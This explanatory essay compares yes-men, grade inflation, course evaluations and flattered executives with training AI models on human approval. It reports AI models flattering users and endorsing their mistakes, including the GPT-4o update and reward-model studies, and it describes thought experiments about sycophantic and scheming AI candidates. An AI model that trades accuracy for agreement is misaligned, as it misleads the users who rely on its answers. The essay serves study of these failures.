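# Yes-men, grade inflation, satisfaction scores and engagement media as analogues of training AI on human approval

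## Approval, quality and the comparison with AI training

Institutions often base rewards on someone's judgement. Students rate lecturers, patients rate hospitals, managers appraise subordinates, and platforms show more of the videos that audiences click on. In each case an evaluator, who may be a person or a group, judges an evaluated party, whose pay, promotion or reach depends on that judgement. The evaluator gives or withholds approval through a rating, vote, choice or click. The institution wants quality, which might be learning, health, a correct answer or sound advice. It measures approval as a proxy because quality is harder to measure.

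Approval is often a good enough proxy for quality. Sometimes, though, ratings rise while the work stays the same or gets worse, as with yes-men and grade inflation. Developers now train AI models on human judgements too, and the models flatter users and agree with them when they should not, which looks like a related fault. Several writers on AI risk treat this as the same problem institutions have long had. Whether they are right depends on what causes the problem in each case.

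### Training a model on people's choices

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard three-step procedure, which the AI company OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

1. Developers take a language model that merely continues whatever text it receives, and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions reliably.
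2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.
3. The first model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

The usual reward model gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j*:

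$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score has no absolute meaning such as "good enough".

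The formula does not include the raters' reasons. One rater may choose an answer because it is correct, another because it is long, confident or matches the rater's politics, and both choices count toward the same score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the procedure as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy and varied preferences. Random noise mostly averages out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns tastes that most raters share.

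Developers know that the score is a proxy, and most subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point. Lambert still regards over-optimization as unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model, meaning that if behaviour is adjusted hard enough to raise the score, the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. RLHF is only one stage of current training. Developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, especially mathematics, and some train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Human preference has the most influence over style and the many matters that no program can check.

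### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put affirming or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. Lambert gives an example from April 2025, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. A user told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". The model replied "That's incredibly powerful" and treated the claim as a large step the user was taking, when it should at least have asked a question or two.

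OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the combined changes had probably weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. This account is a developer's early diagnosis, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI released several changes at once and wrote only that each may have contributed.

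*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophancy" to ancient Athens, where a *sukophantēs* (literally a "fig-revealer") made false accusations for personal gain. The modern sense, servile flattery, still implies a motive, but AI researchers infer sycophancy from outward behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured whether people perceive the resulting answers as sycophantic, and they prefer the term "agreeableness bias" for such findings. This matters for any comparison with human flatterers, because a courtier flatters to get something, while a definition based on accuracy and judgement describes behaviour without specifying its cause.

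### Who made the comparison

The institutional half of the argument dates from 1975, when the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their publications, so professors reasonably focus on publishing. Kerr argued that people work out what earns the reward and do that, so an organization disappointed in its staff should first look at what it rewards.

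Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed that this is folly. They argued that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A police department, for example, may in practice need its officers to do a good deal of "social work". If Boettger and Greer are right, a gap between the reward and the stated aim is not evidence of failure unless someone also shows that the unrewarded goal has suffered.

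Also in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the shorter version that most people now mean by Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the failures covered by this slogan into four types, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains in simple terms.

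- In the regressional type, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets taller players, but not the best ones.
- In the extremal type, selection is so strong that it reaches cases unlike any that produced the original correlation.
- In the causal type, the measure goes along with the goal without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of reward models under pressure, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model may come to score length, and padding an answer then raises its score and adds no information.
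- In the adversarial type, somebody or something manipulates the measure on purpose.

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, brought the two literatures together in the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, titled "You get what you measure". How to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can be learned by trial and error, because the result is quick and easy to measure, but how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't be learned in the same way. Other pairs in the essay include reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and improving the life satisfaction people report and helping them live well. Institutions already favour the measurable half of each pair. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap, since it can search through far more strategies than any person or firm, and that this will "combine with and amplify existing institutional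 and social dynamics".

The essay is a forecast and reports no data. Christiano allows for a long period in which people notice the failures, improve their proxies and ban the worst abuses, but he expects the systems to eventually grow too complex for such repairs. He compared the early stages to corporate lobbying and to principal-agent problems, in which one party must rely on another whose knowledge and actions it cannot fully see. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, disputed that the research on such problems supports the forecast.

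Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, illustrated a similar worry with a story in 2021. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés, references or a trusted adult to ask. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. The child could pick the candidate whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's, but that would be a bad way to run a company. A trial period does not help much either, because the child will judge it by which candidate made the child happiest and by how much money appears to be in the bank.

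The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, which selects a model by its outward behaviour. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and reports that more optimistic researchers find it too anthropomorphic. They argue that a model may have no long-term goals and that training may well reach an honest model more easily than a flattering one. The conclusion also depends heavily on the story's premise that the evaluator understands much less than the candidates and has nobody to ask. An adult who could consult an accountant would choose better. How well the story applies to a real case therefore depends on how closely the real evaluator resembles the eight-year-old.

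### Quality plus whatever else pleases

"Ratings go up and quality goes down" is loose enough to cover several different situations, and a little algebra separates them. Write approval as

$$A = Q + B$$

where *Q* is quality and *B* is everything else that pleases the evaluator: charm, agreement, a generous grade, a confident tone. (The letters have nothing to do with Kerr's.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the same set-up with different names, a measure equal to a goal plus a discrepancy.

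Now suppose that an institution, or a training algorithm, favours candidates with high *A*. The candidates could be lecturers or they could be possible answers to a prompt. If *Q* and *B* follow bell curves, each extra point of approval brings, on average, this much extra quality:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,B)}$$

Var (variance) measures how much a quantity differs between candidates. Cov (covariance) is positive when *Q* and *B* tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The bottom of the fraction, the variance of approval, cannot be negative, so selecting on approval lowers average quality only if the top, Var(*Q*) + Cov(*Q*,*B*), is negative.

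The table covers a case in which the other pleasing things (*B*) vary twice as much as quality (*Q*), with standard deviations of 2 and 1. It shows results for two values of the correlation between them. The last row is for an institution that keeps only the 10% of candidates with the highest approval.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(*Q*,*B*) | 0 | −1.2 |
| Var(*Q*) + Cov(*Q*,*B*) | 1 | −0.2 |
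| Variance of approval | 5 | 2.6 |
| Quality per extra point of approval | +0.2 | about −0.08 |
| Average quality of the top tenth, relative to all candidates | +0.78 | −0.22 |

With no correlation, approval is a poor guide to quality, but selecting on it still raises quality by 0.78 compared with a random draw. Selecting on quality itself would have raised it by about 1.75, so more than half of the possible gain is lost. With a correlation of −0.6, the institution would do better to choose at random.

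People who complain about ratings tend to confuse quality that rises less than it could with quality that falls. The first is a reason to look for a better measure, while the second is a reason to stop using the current one. A weak correlation between ratings and quality establishes only the first. To establish the second, a researcher must measure quality separately and find that it falls as approval rises.

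By the formula, the worse outcome requires a correlation below −0.5 in the example, and below −SD(*Q*)/SD(*B*) in general. If candidates differ more in quality than in everything else that pleases, no correlation is negative enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume this larger spread in quality in their bell-curve result, so they find what they call a "benign" Goodhart's law, in which the measure stops tracking the goal among the very top scorers but the goal keeps rising anyway.

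A negative covariance can arise in at least two ways. First, effort is limited, so a lecturer who spends an extra hour being entertaining has one less hour for marking. Second, quality sometimes requires saying unwelcome things, which makes the better answer less pleasant. Researchers have derived a related condition for when RLHF amplifies sycophancy. Both the covariance and the spread of *B* can also change over time. Once a reward depends on approval, those being evaluated look for new ways to please, so *B* starts to vary more and a measure that was only weak can become harmful.

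The assumption of a bell curve matters a good deal here. For mild selection the sign rule holds whatever the distributions, but strong selection depends on rare extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a goal and a discrepancy that are independent of each other, so the covariance is zero and the rule predicts no harm. It shows that when the discrepancy produces far more extreme values than the goal does, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The very highest scores then come mostly from extreme values of *B*. By the paper's rough estimate for such cases, even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal, which is very high by the standards of social science, can become counter-productive for any selection stricter than about the top half. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given kind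 of approval produces such extreme values.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

An analogy supports a prediction only if the same cause operates in both cases. Suppose lecturers' ratings at a university have risen without any gain in learning because lecturers have been marking generously and students return the favour. A chatbot's ratings may also rise without any gain in accuracy, but the chatbot gives no marks, so the university's experience gives no basis for predicting this. If the lecturers' ratings rose instead because students mistake fluent delivery for clear explanation, the experience may carry over rather well, since a fluent answer can mislead a rater in the same way. In terms of the formula, testing an analogy means asking what *B* consists of and what ties it to *Q*. Six questions cover most of this.

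- *What can the evaluator see?* A diner can taste the soup. A patient usually cannot tell whether an operation was necessary. The less of the quality an evaluator can observe, the more approval has to go by outward signs of it. An RLHF rater sees the whole answer, but may have neither the time nor the knowledge to check it.
- *Does the evaluator's own opinion matter?* If the work touches on something the evaluator already believes, or on the evaluator's own merits, agreement pleases. Wherever the evaluator is mistaken, agreement then comes directly at the expense of quality.
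- *What can the evaluated party offer in return?* A lecturer controls grades and a doctor controls prescriptions. A model has only its answer to offer, although for a user in search of reassurance that may be enough.
- *When does the evaluator judge?* Someone who rates advice on the spot knows how it felt to receive it. Someone who rates it a year later also knows how it turned out. RLHF raters generally judge straight after reading.
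- *How does the institution record the judgement?* It makes a difference whether the evaluated party can find out who gave which rating, and whether the evaluator awards stars or makes a choice. Everyone can receive five stars. In a comparison between two answers one of them has to lose, so average scores cannot creep upwards in the way that grades do, though the raters' shared tastes come through all the same.
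- *What does the optimizing?* A person who notices what pleases may still have professional pride, or a reputation with people other than the evaluator. An organization may hire and promote by the score without anyone in it setting out to please. A training algorithm adjusts a model over a very large number of scored answers, and professional standards affect the result only so far as the reward signals or the earlier training reflect them.

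## Agreeing with the person who judges

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that a worker can end up repeating the boss's opinion even when the boss wants only the truth and the worker has no wish to flatter anyone. People who complain about yes-men usually blame the vanity of bosses who like to hear that they are right, and that is probably part of the cause too.

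### Paying someone to match an opinion

The theory concerns firms that cannot easily measure a worker's output and rely on a supervisor's judgement instead. Robin Hanson's essay *Why Yes Men* explains it with a boss who needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can investigate, and more effort gives a more accurate answer. Nobody will ever learn the true number, but the boss has a rough estimate of it. To reward careful work, the boss has little choice but to pay more the closer the worker's report is to that estimate.

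This works well if the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, but problems start once the worker picks up a hint. Without a hint, the worker's best estimate of the truth is also the best available guess at the boss's estimate, because both are estimates of the same number, and careful work brings the two closer together on average.

Suppose the worker's own evidence has an error variance of 1, meaning its squared error averages 1. The boss's estimate is less accurate, with an error variance of 4. The worker also has a hint of the boss's estimate, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, and the hint differs from that estimate with an error variance of 1. All the errors are independent, and neither person has any other information.

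The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. As evidence about the truth, the hint has an error variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and the worker's own evidence has one of 1, so an honest worker gives the hint a weight of 1/6 and their own evidence 5/6. The weights swap when the worker is guessing the boss's estimate, because the hint then has an error variance of 1 and the worker's own evidence has one of 1 + 4 = 5. If the evidence points to 10 and the hint to 4, the honest report is 9 and the report most likely to please is 5.

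| | Honest report | Report aimed at the boss's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the worker's own evidence | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Weight on the hint | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Report when the evidence is 10 and the hint is 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Average squared distance from the truth | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| Average squared distance from the boss's estimate | 3.5 | 0.83 |

The boss's unaided estimate already had an error variance of 4, so a report with an error variance of 3.5 is hardly worth paying for. Even a boss who knows exactly how the worker arrived at the report, and combines it with the original estimate in the best possible way, still has an error variance of about 3.5, compared with about 0.8 for the honest report. The noise in the hint obscures most of the worker's evidence.

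The hint also weakens the incentive to work on the problem. Without it, a small cut in the error variance of the worker's evidence reduces the expected squared gap to the boss's estimate by the same amount. With the hint, that cut reduces the gap by only 1/36 as much, while an equal cut in the hint's error variance reduces it by 25/36 of that amount. The worker therefore gains 25 times as much from an hour spent learning the boss's opinion as from an hour that improves knowledge of the problem equally. In terms of *A* = *Q* + *B*, closeness to the boss's opinion belongs to *B*, and here the worker gives up *Q* to gain it.

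A flat wage would remove the reason to conform, but also the reason to make an effort. Prendergast found that firms may still do best to keep their workers honest by giving up incentive pay, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, studied firms whose supervisors may rate their favourites too kindly. Checking the supervisors' decisions directly risks creating yes-men, so firms may prefer to make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though everyone knows the rules sometimes reward the wrong person.

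### Two replies, and another way to get agreement

Perhaps workers become yes-men because their contracts are badly designed. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued that under optimal contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth, and the firm does as well as it could in the ideal case.

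The worked example shows roughly how a contract could do this. The boss asks for the evidence and the hint separately instead of asking for a single number. The boss then uses the 10 and the 4 to calculate the estimate a well-informed worker would expect the boss to have, which is 5, and pays the worker according to how accurate that prediction is. The worker can now report the 10 without losing pay, because the formula already accounts for the hint.

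For such a contract to work, the boss must know how reliable each piece of information is and commit to the formula in advance. The worker must admit to having a hint. Some false pairs of numbers lead to the same prediction as the true pair, so the worker must also prefer honesty when lying would pay equally well. The stakes must be high because the worker's evidence has so little effect on the prediction. But high stakes also make it even more profitable to find out what the boss thinks, so the contract works best if the worker cannot improve the hint.

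Hanson objects that real bosses do not behave like the ones Prendergast describes. A boss who wanted independent reports would keep quiet about their own estimate until the last moment, because a worker who knows it exactly can copy it and do no work. But bosses with yes-men typically make their opinions clear and let their subordinates compare notes.

Hanson suggests that bosses who want agreement may be showing dominance. Or they may have bosses of their own who judge them in the same way, so that a manager whose subordinates disagree looks like a fool. Such a manager would want agreement for its own sake but would also want to seem open to dissent. Chief executives are in a similar position with investors and customers. Hanson offers no data for this. But if it is right, hiding the boss's opinion would do little to stop most yes-men, because their bosses never wanted an independent report.

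Advisers can also pander when their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with the boss and they largely want what the boss wants. In an example from *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows the value of each of two projects. One is worth either 1 or 7, the other either 4 or 6, and the boss knows only that each project's two possible values are equally likely. The boss can also reject both projects, which is worth, say, 5.2 to the boss and nothing to the adviser.

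If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommended 1-or-7 project would be worth 7. A recommended 4-or-6 project would be worth only 5 on average, and the boss would reject it. So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends the one worth 1 a third of the time, although both the adviser and the boss would prefer the other. The boss knows about the pandering but still accepts the recommendation, because the project is worth more than 5.2 on average. Prendergast's worker guesses at the boss's private opinion, whereas this adviser favours whatever will look good on the public facts.

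### Agreement as a sign of competence

An evaluator may also reward agreement because it is evidence of good judgement. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, use this idea to explain slanted news. In their model, readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is rationally think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe, so newspapers slant their reports towards those beliefs to gain a reputation for quality.

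A small calculation shows why the inference is reasonable. A reader is 80% confident of a claim and thinks that a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who tosses a coin. The reader therefore expects an expert to agree 80% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the chance that the source is an expert from 50% to 62%, and disagreement lowers it to 29%. An expert who knows that the claim is false therefore loses standing by saying so, even when the reader reasons correctly and without vanity.

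If the truth comes out afterwards, a source that was right has a 67% chance of being an expert, whether or not it agreed with the reader, and a source that was wrong has no chance. With these figures, an editor who cares only about reputation and knows that the reader is mistaken does better by being honest if the truth has more than about a one in three chance of coming out.

The calculation assumes that the reader expects unslanted reporting. A reader who suspected slant would learn less from agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict the same general pattern, with less slant where readers receive independent evidence about the truth. They also show that slant can leave everyone in the market worse off, including readers who reason correctly. RLHF raters usually judge on the spot, so their position is close to that of readers who never learn the truth.

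### Flattered chief executives

Data on yes-men are harder to find than theories, partly because few people admit to being one. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) gathered some by survey for *Set up for a Fall*. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 42% replied. They excluded executives who left within three years and those with too few responses from outside directors, which left 451.

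They also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives: outside directors who sat on boards with them and senior managers who had been in contact with them. Of these, 3,135 (41%) replied. In the past year, the average respondent had exaggerated a compliment about the executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had agreed with the executive's view of such an issue without fully sharing it 3.31 times. In an earlier interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading a company through a rough patch. The manager said that industry conditions had also been improving and might have been the main reason, "but I didn't mention that".

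Flattery went mostly to executives with high social standing, such as those with many board seats and degrees from elite universities, especially when the people around them had less. This is consistent with people flattering for personal gain. Earlier field research that Park and colleagues review found that people who flatter their superiors tend to get better appraisals and higher pay, and that managers who flatter a chief executive are more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another board. How much flattery an executive received had almost no correlation (−0.03) with what colleagues really thought of the executive's judgement and leadership.

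The more flattery executives received, the further they rated their own judgement and leadership above their colleagues' ratings of them. Executives with this kind of overconfidence were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the poor results then tended to continue. The individual links are modest, with correlations of 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.29 between flattery and later changes of strategy.

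When performance was at least one standard deviation below average, one standard deviation more flattery was associated with a 64% higher likelihood that the board would dismiss the executive. This increase is relative, so a 10% risk would become about 16%.

This works differently from Prendergast's problem, though the two look similar. Park et al. also counted how often colleagues had given executives bad news, for instance about the company's performance or its competitors, and found that flattered executives heard no less of it. Most of the potential flatterers were not on the executive's own staff. The damage seems to have come from the executives' inflated view of themselves rather than from missing information, so checking whether advisers get their facts right would not detect it.

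Park and colleagues observed executives rather than assigning flattery at random, so something else about the flattered executives may explain part of the result. The main findings held when they controlled for earlier flattery and, among the 313 executives with the necessary data, for earlier overconfidence. Their measure of overconfidence treats ratings by an executive's colleagues as more accurate than the executive's own. The dismissal result comes from a supplementary analysis that depends on a long chain of estimated links. All the companies were American.

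### Reward models and the user's opinion

A language model can't be promoted, but RLHF can still train it to agree if agreement gets a higher score. Researchers can check whether agreement does get a higher score.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. The language model GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. Fit with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but no single feature changed its chance of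 winning by more than about 6%.

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's main model at the time, on 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, an imaginary user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversations.

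Human raters, who could not look anything up, also mostly preferred the helpful corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the people who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool an independent judge who cannot check it, not that raters reward agreement with their own views.

Selecting answers by the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

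Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out why the effect can go either way. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the answer's reward score and *β* is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and let *a* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the mistake. The change in the rate of agreement is

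$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,e^{\beta r})}{\mathrm{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where E stands for the average, and both parts refer to the answers that the model gave before this training. The bottom is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. For light training this comes down to comparing two averages: sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough, even if corrections do better on average.

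Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 40% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With *β* = 1, training raises agreement to 64%. If the model were confident about the facts and so agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise agreement to just 2.7%.

The gap in scores depends on how raters choose between agreeing and correcting answers, but not on a simple majority. In the usual reward model, it depends on the agreeing answers' average log-odds, the logarithm of their chance of winning divided by their chance of losing. For example, raters might compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections, preferring it 60% of the time to nine of them but only 1% of the time to the tenth, which is superb. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, at about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average, even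 though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

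They then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher. For each prompt, they drew several new answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This may also be why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed results, since scores can favor agreement on some kinds of prompt and correction on others.

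It is not very surprising that the two groups moved apart, because reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to pick the winning answers. The result does show that the average gap, measured on another model's answers, is enough to predict the direction. The 30 to 40% figure is more informative, because it means that these reward models favoured the truth on most prompts but the user's error on a large minority. It does not measure how often a chatbot would agree in practice, since Shapira and colleagues had the agreeing answers deliberately written to agree.

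### When the rater is also the user

Prendergast's worker tries to match the opinion of the person who pays. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, but in RLHF the user and the rater may be different people. Raters might still favour answers that agree with a stranger because agreement seems kinder or more supportive. They might also prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and users who rate answers to their own prompts will often have expressed those beliefs in the prompts.

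Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from others. They have not tested this. If it is true, an obvious remedy would be to use raters who did not write the prompts.

The worked example supports this. The prompt is an excellent hint of the evaluator's opinion when the user is the rater, but a poor one when a stranger is. If the error variance of the worker's hint rises from 1 to 45, the report most likely to please gives the hint a weight of only 1/10. With evidence of 10 and a hint of 4, that report is 9.4, close to the honest 9.9. But changing the rater would not remove the incentive to repeat a popular misconception, because the stranger is likely to hold it too.

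OpenAI's trouble with its GPT-4o update fits the conjecture, since the people clicking thumbs-up were rating answers to their own messages. But the update combined too many changes to be a strong test.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, make a broader comparison using three collections of human choices between answers. They had an AI grader assess how far the answers agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

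- In Anthropic's dataset, the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, crowdworkers judged the answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The gap was 10.6 percentage points.
- On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, it was 8.6 points.
- In Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries in order to study differences in values, it was 1.5 points.

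In all three collections the most common result was a tie. When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the same-person conjecture. But the collections also differ in their questions, raters and rating instructions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from people judging answers to their own prompts.

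The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. For correct factual claims, it was more than 14 points both on Chatbot Arena and in Anthropic's data. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it, because raters should prefer an answer that confirms a correct claim.

The data can still do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many such choices may learn that agreement earns reward in general, and go on agreeing when the user is wrong. The newspapers that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe exploit a similar pattern, in which agreement goes along with accuracy often enough that sensible readers reward agreement.

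Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how giving an already trained model more information about the user affects its answers. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In Prendergast's setting, too, a worker with a better hint of the boss's opinion relies more on that hint. But the models' agreement also increased when a conversation with a different person came before the question, so better information about the user cannot fully explain the increase.

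## Trading leniency for good ratings: grades and course evaluations

Unlike a yes-man, who has little to offer except agreement, a lecturer can also offer good grades. Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their lecturers, usually in the last weeks of a course and before final grades come out. Administrators use the average ratings when they decide on hiring, pay and promotion. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, describes this as an exchange. Students need good grades and lecturers need good evaluations, so students can reward lenient grading and punish strict grading. This can happen without an explicit deal if lecturers notice that demanding courses get worse ratings.

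Critics of course evaluations often conflate the claim that pressure for good ratings makes lecturers grade more leniently with the claim that lenient grading reduces learning. Either could be true without the other. Lenient grading may harm students even when the lecturer's motive is kindness, and a lecturer who gives high grades to get good ratings may not change how much students learn.

### Does the pressure for ratings raise grades?

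Much of the evidence for the first claim is about timing. At the University of North Texas, the average grade rose from 2.49 in 1984 to 2.86 in 2005, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, points out that in the 1980s universities made student ratings a standard part of judging lecturers. According to an article from the American Association of University Professors, grades rose more at private colleges, which often put more emphasis on "customer satisfaction". Lenient graders gain higher enrolment as well as better ratings.

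Universities changed in many other ways over those decades, and grades also rose in high schools, where student ratings rarely decide a teacher's career. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average high-school grades in the United States have risen by 0.48 points since the mid-1980s, compared with 0.35 in colleges, and that standardized test scores have not kept pace. Something other than course evaluations must be pushing up high-school grades, and it could be doing the same in colleges.

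Lecturers who give higher grades tend to get better ratings, but good teaching could produce both. Krautmann and Sander (1999) therefore compared lecturers whose students had learned about the same amount. The generous graders still got better ratings, so leniency probably raises ratings. This doesn't show whether lecturers become more lenient to get better ratings. The best test of that would track lecturers' grading before and after their ratings began to count, and compare it with the grading of similar lecturers whose ratings never counted.

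### Ratings and later results

The US Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to check whether ratings track learning. It randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses, and all sections of a course take the same exam. All students must then take harder courses that build on the first ones, whatever their interests.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the U.S. Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. They estimated how much each introductory calculus professor raised their students' results, both in that course and in later courses that require calculus, such as mechanics and aeronautics.

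Professors got better ratings on all six questions that Carrell and West report if their students did well in calculus, but worse ratings on all six if their students did well later, although three of the negative relationships were significant only at the 10% level. Carrell and West also ranked the professors by their ratings for effectiveness in "facilitating my learning", and this ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with current results and −0.31 with later ones. The professor who came last for later results had the sixth-best ratings.

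If later results are the right measure of quality, a university that promotes professors on these ratings would do better to choose at random, though the harm would be small. A difference of one standard deviation between professors changed later results by only 0.05 standard deviations, so a professor with ratings one standard deviation higher would lower later results by about 0.015 standard deviations.

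Lenient grading can't explain the pattern, because the calculus professors graded exams jointly and set no quizzes or assignments of their own. One professor marked the first question for every student in the course, and another marked the second. So some of the clearest evidence that ratings reward the wrong thing comes from a setting where professors couldn't trade lenient grades for good ratings.

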